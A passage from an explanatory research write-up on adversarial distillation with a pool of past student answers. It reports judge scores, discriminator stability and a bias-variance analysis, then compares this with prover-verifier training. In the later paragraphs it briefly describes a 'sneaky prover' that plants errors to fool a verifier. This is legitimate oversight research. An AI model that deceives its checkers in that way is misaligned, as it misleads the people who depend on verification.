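The researchers trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the teacher answers released with GAD and kept its schedule of passes. Three language models then graded the students' answers to four sets of prompts, of which only one came from the same source as the training prompts. A score of 50 means that the grader rated the student's answers and the reference answers equally. The table averages the four sets:

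| Student | Judge | Before distillation | GAD | GAD with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 48.1 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen | Gemma-3-27B-IT | 42.4 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 46.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama | Gemma-3-27B-IT | 39.8 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool added 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. That is small in absolute terms, but GAD itself improved on the untrained Qwen student by only 0.6 points under the first judge. The pool did better in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set. The combinations share prompts and reference answers, so the researchers warn against treating them as 24 independent tests. They ran three matched pairs of training runs for each student.

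The discriminator's accuracy also became steadier. In one run of 748 updates, the researchers measured it on the student's newest answers before each update. It fell below 50%, the level of random guessing, six times with GAD and once with the pool. The lowest value rose from 41.4% to 46.1%, while the average hardly changed, from 89.4% to 90.3%. Dips were rare in both cases, and each discriminator faced a different student, so the comparison doesn't isolate the discriminator's own stability.

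In another test, the two final discriminators ranked the same answers to 128 new prompts. Their rankings for each prompt had an average correlation of 0.80, so the pool changed some of the ordering that GRPO uses. This doesn't establish that the change caused the better grades.

It is also unclear how much the settings matter, because the paper reports results only for $\rho = ½$ and a pool of 4,096 comparisons. It mentions trials that drew recent or difficult comparisons from the pool more often, but gives no results for them.

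At that size, the pool covers just 16 training steps, about 2% of the adversarial phase, so an error that disappeared for 20 steps would no longer be in it. The gains are therefore evidence that a short memory helps with rapid changes in the student, but they provide little evidence about errors that return much later. Kirchner's stored solutions cover a longer period, since each round can last thousands of steps.

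### Outdated frequencies and lasting labels

Shrivastava and colleagues justify their buffer of old pictures by noting that every picture the refiner has ever made is fake. The old pictures are still correctly labeled, but the ideal discriminator also depends on how often the current generator makes each kind of picture, and training on old pictures misrepresents those frequencies.

Suppose the student in the two-answer example improves until it matches the teacher, with 80% A and 20% B, while the pool is still half A and half B. Without the pool, an ideal discriminator would score both answers the same. With the pool, the negatives are 65% A and 35% B, so A scores 0.21 and B scores −0.56. GRPO scales this gap up to a full-strength update, which pushes the student past the teacher's 80% A. The bias fades as newer answers fill the pool, which takes longer if the pool is large.

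The Meta researchers treat this as a trade-off between bias and variance. By their analysis, the pool brings the learned reward closer to the ideal one if it reduces the variance by more than it adds in squared bias. If the variance fell from 1.0 to 0.7, for example, any squared bias below 0.3 would be worth accepting. They assume this condition holds and do not measure either quantity. Lower variance isn't guaranteed, because the discriminator's batch doesn't grow.

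A verifier's target for a given solution does not change as the prover changes. A solution containing 42 + 126 = 158 is wrong whichever prover wrote it and however rarely the current prover makes that mistake. The mixture of old and new solutions only determines how much each one counts in training.

Training on old solutions still affects an imperfect verifier that relies on style, because those solutions can weaken the link between the newest prover's style and correctness. The verifier may then be less accurate on that prover's work, but harder to fool by copying its style. So the distortion that biases a discriminator's reward can be useful in a verifier.

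The gains in distillation may not carry over to provers, because GAD's discriminator does not measure correctness. If the student solves a problem correctly in its own way, its solution enters the pool as a negative example, and the discriminator keeps learning to score it below the teacher's solution, even if the teacher's is wrong.

A pool of past solutions is limited even when every label is right, because it contains only errors that past provers made. If the sneaky prover found one new kind of error in each of five rounds, training on those five kinds might not teach the verifier to recognise a sixth. Many of the stored errors may also be too easy to be useful. The sneaky solutions from Kirchner's early rounds often had several obvious mistakes, and if each round had an equal share of the verifier's training data, they would take up as much of it as the subtler ones that came later.
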